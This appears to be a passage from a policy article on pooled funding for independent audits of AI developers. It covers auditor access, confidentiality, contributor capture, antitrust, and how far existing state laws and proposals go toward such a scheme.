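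A law could give auditors stronger rights of access. Illinois's SB 315 gives them access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although developers choose the auditors. The draft Great American AI Act would give licensed IVOs timely access to unredacted records and to staff, but developers would again hire their own IVO. Kalkar and colleagues propose adding an arbitration authority with the final say in disputes over access. The authority would have to rule quickly, or a developer could delay the audit until after releasing the model.

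#### Keeping secrets

Developers reasonably fear that an auditor will take what it learns to a competitor. Rotating auditors increases this risk, since the team that studied one company's training methods may be auditing a rival a few years later.

Anthropic's framework would forbid evaluators to copy, keep or disclose confidential information, but would otherwise leave them mostly free to publish. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, at the developer's offices. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. The fund could go further by rotating audit organizations among developers while barring each employee from auditing two rival developers within, say, two years. That would protect secrets better, but an organization with 15 employees would have trouble staffing its next audit.

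### Could the contributors capture the fund?

Developers that can't choose an auditor may try to influence whoever does. In the example, the largest contributor provides $14 million of the $40 million budget. If payment were voluntary, that contributor could threaten to leave, and its departure would cut the fund's income by 35%.

Koivula and Tlaie rely on an independent nonprofit to keep developers from choosing their auditors, while giving both industry and civil society some input. Starting the fund through the Frontier Model Forum would be quick, but the companies awaiting assessment would influence the fund's first rules and perhaps its first managers. Kalkar and colleagues let companies give technical advice on what an audit needs to cover, but not vote on who conducts it.

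A company can voluntarily give up some control over the overseers it funds, as Meta did with its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to fund the board for six years, or about $22 million a year. The trust's legal entity employs the board members on contract, and separate trustees must agree before anyone ends a contract early, so Meta can't take the money back or dismiss a critic on its own. But the board depends on Meta to add more money, so the company's influence grows as the trust runs low.

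Public money can reduce that influence. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. Committees independent of these sponsors evaluate its projects. If taxpayers covered half of the AI fund in the example, the largest developer would provide about 18% of the budget instead of 35%.

If payment is compulsory, companies can't threaten to leave, but they could still lobby the public body that approves the budget. The PCAOB is funded by a levy and is not run by accounting firms, but its political overseers still cut its budget.

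#### Antitrust

Competitors that set up a shared fund may also run into antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Koivula and Tlaie argue that having an independent nonprofit run the fund would reduce this risk. They cite the AI Safety Fund, a research fund backed by developers and foundations and initially run by the nonprofit Meridian Institute.

A shared fund works best if the companies do little more than pay into it. If they agreed among themselves on the most an auditor could earn, they would be fixing the price of their own oversight. They might also learn about each other's release dates from the fund's schedule. The administrator should therefore set the fees itself and keep each developer's plans from the others. A law requiring the payments should reduce the antitrust risk further, since the companies would be following a statute instead of making a private agreement.

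### What anyone has tried

Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many of the bodies their proposed fund needs, including its administrator, do not exist or have no mandate for this work. Some parts of the design are already in use or written into law.

| Part of the design | Closest example in AI | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory payment | New York's levy, from January 2027 | It pays for a state office, not for auditors |
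| Pooled money | The AI Safety Fund | It pays for research, and contributions are voluntary |
| Officially approved auditors | California's designation of IVOs, due by 2028, and a Connecticut pilot with up to five IVOs | California does not require any developer to use one |
| Compulsory audits | Illinois, every year from 2028 | The developer hires the auditor |
| Assigned auditors | Proposals only | No state law that Kalkar and colleagues describe assigns an auditor to a developer |
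| Random re-checks | Proposals only | An agreed way to repeat an AI audit |
| Published findings | METR's reports on OpenAI and Anthropic | The developer decides whether to invite METR and can redact some information |

Lawmakers have had trouble even requiring audits. An early version of California's SB 53 would have made large developers hire an outside auditor every year, but the legislature removed the requirement. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, no bill requiring independent AI audits had become law in California by July 2026.

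A government could test assigning auditors to developers without first setting up a fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by an outside expert, known as a "skilled person". The regulator can appoint the reviewer itself, and the firm pays either way. Before the first audits in 2028, Illinois could amend its law to let a state agency pick each developer's auditor in the same way. The auditor would still depend on the company it audits for its fee, so the state should set the amount in advance and require payment before the work begins.
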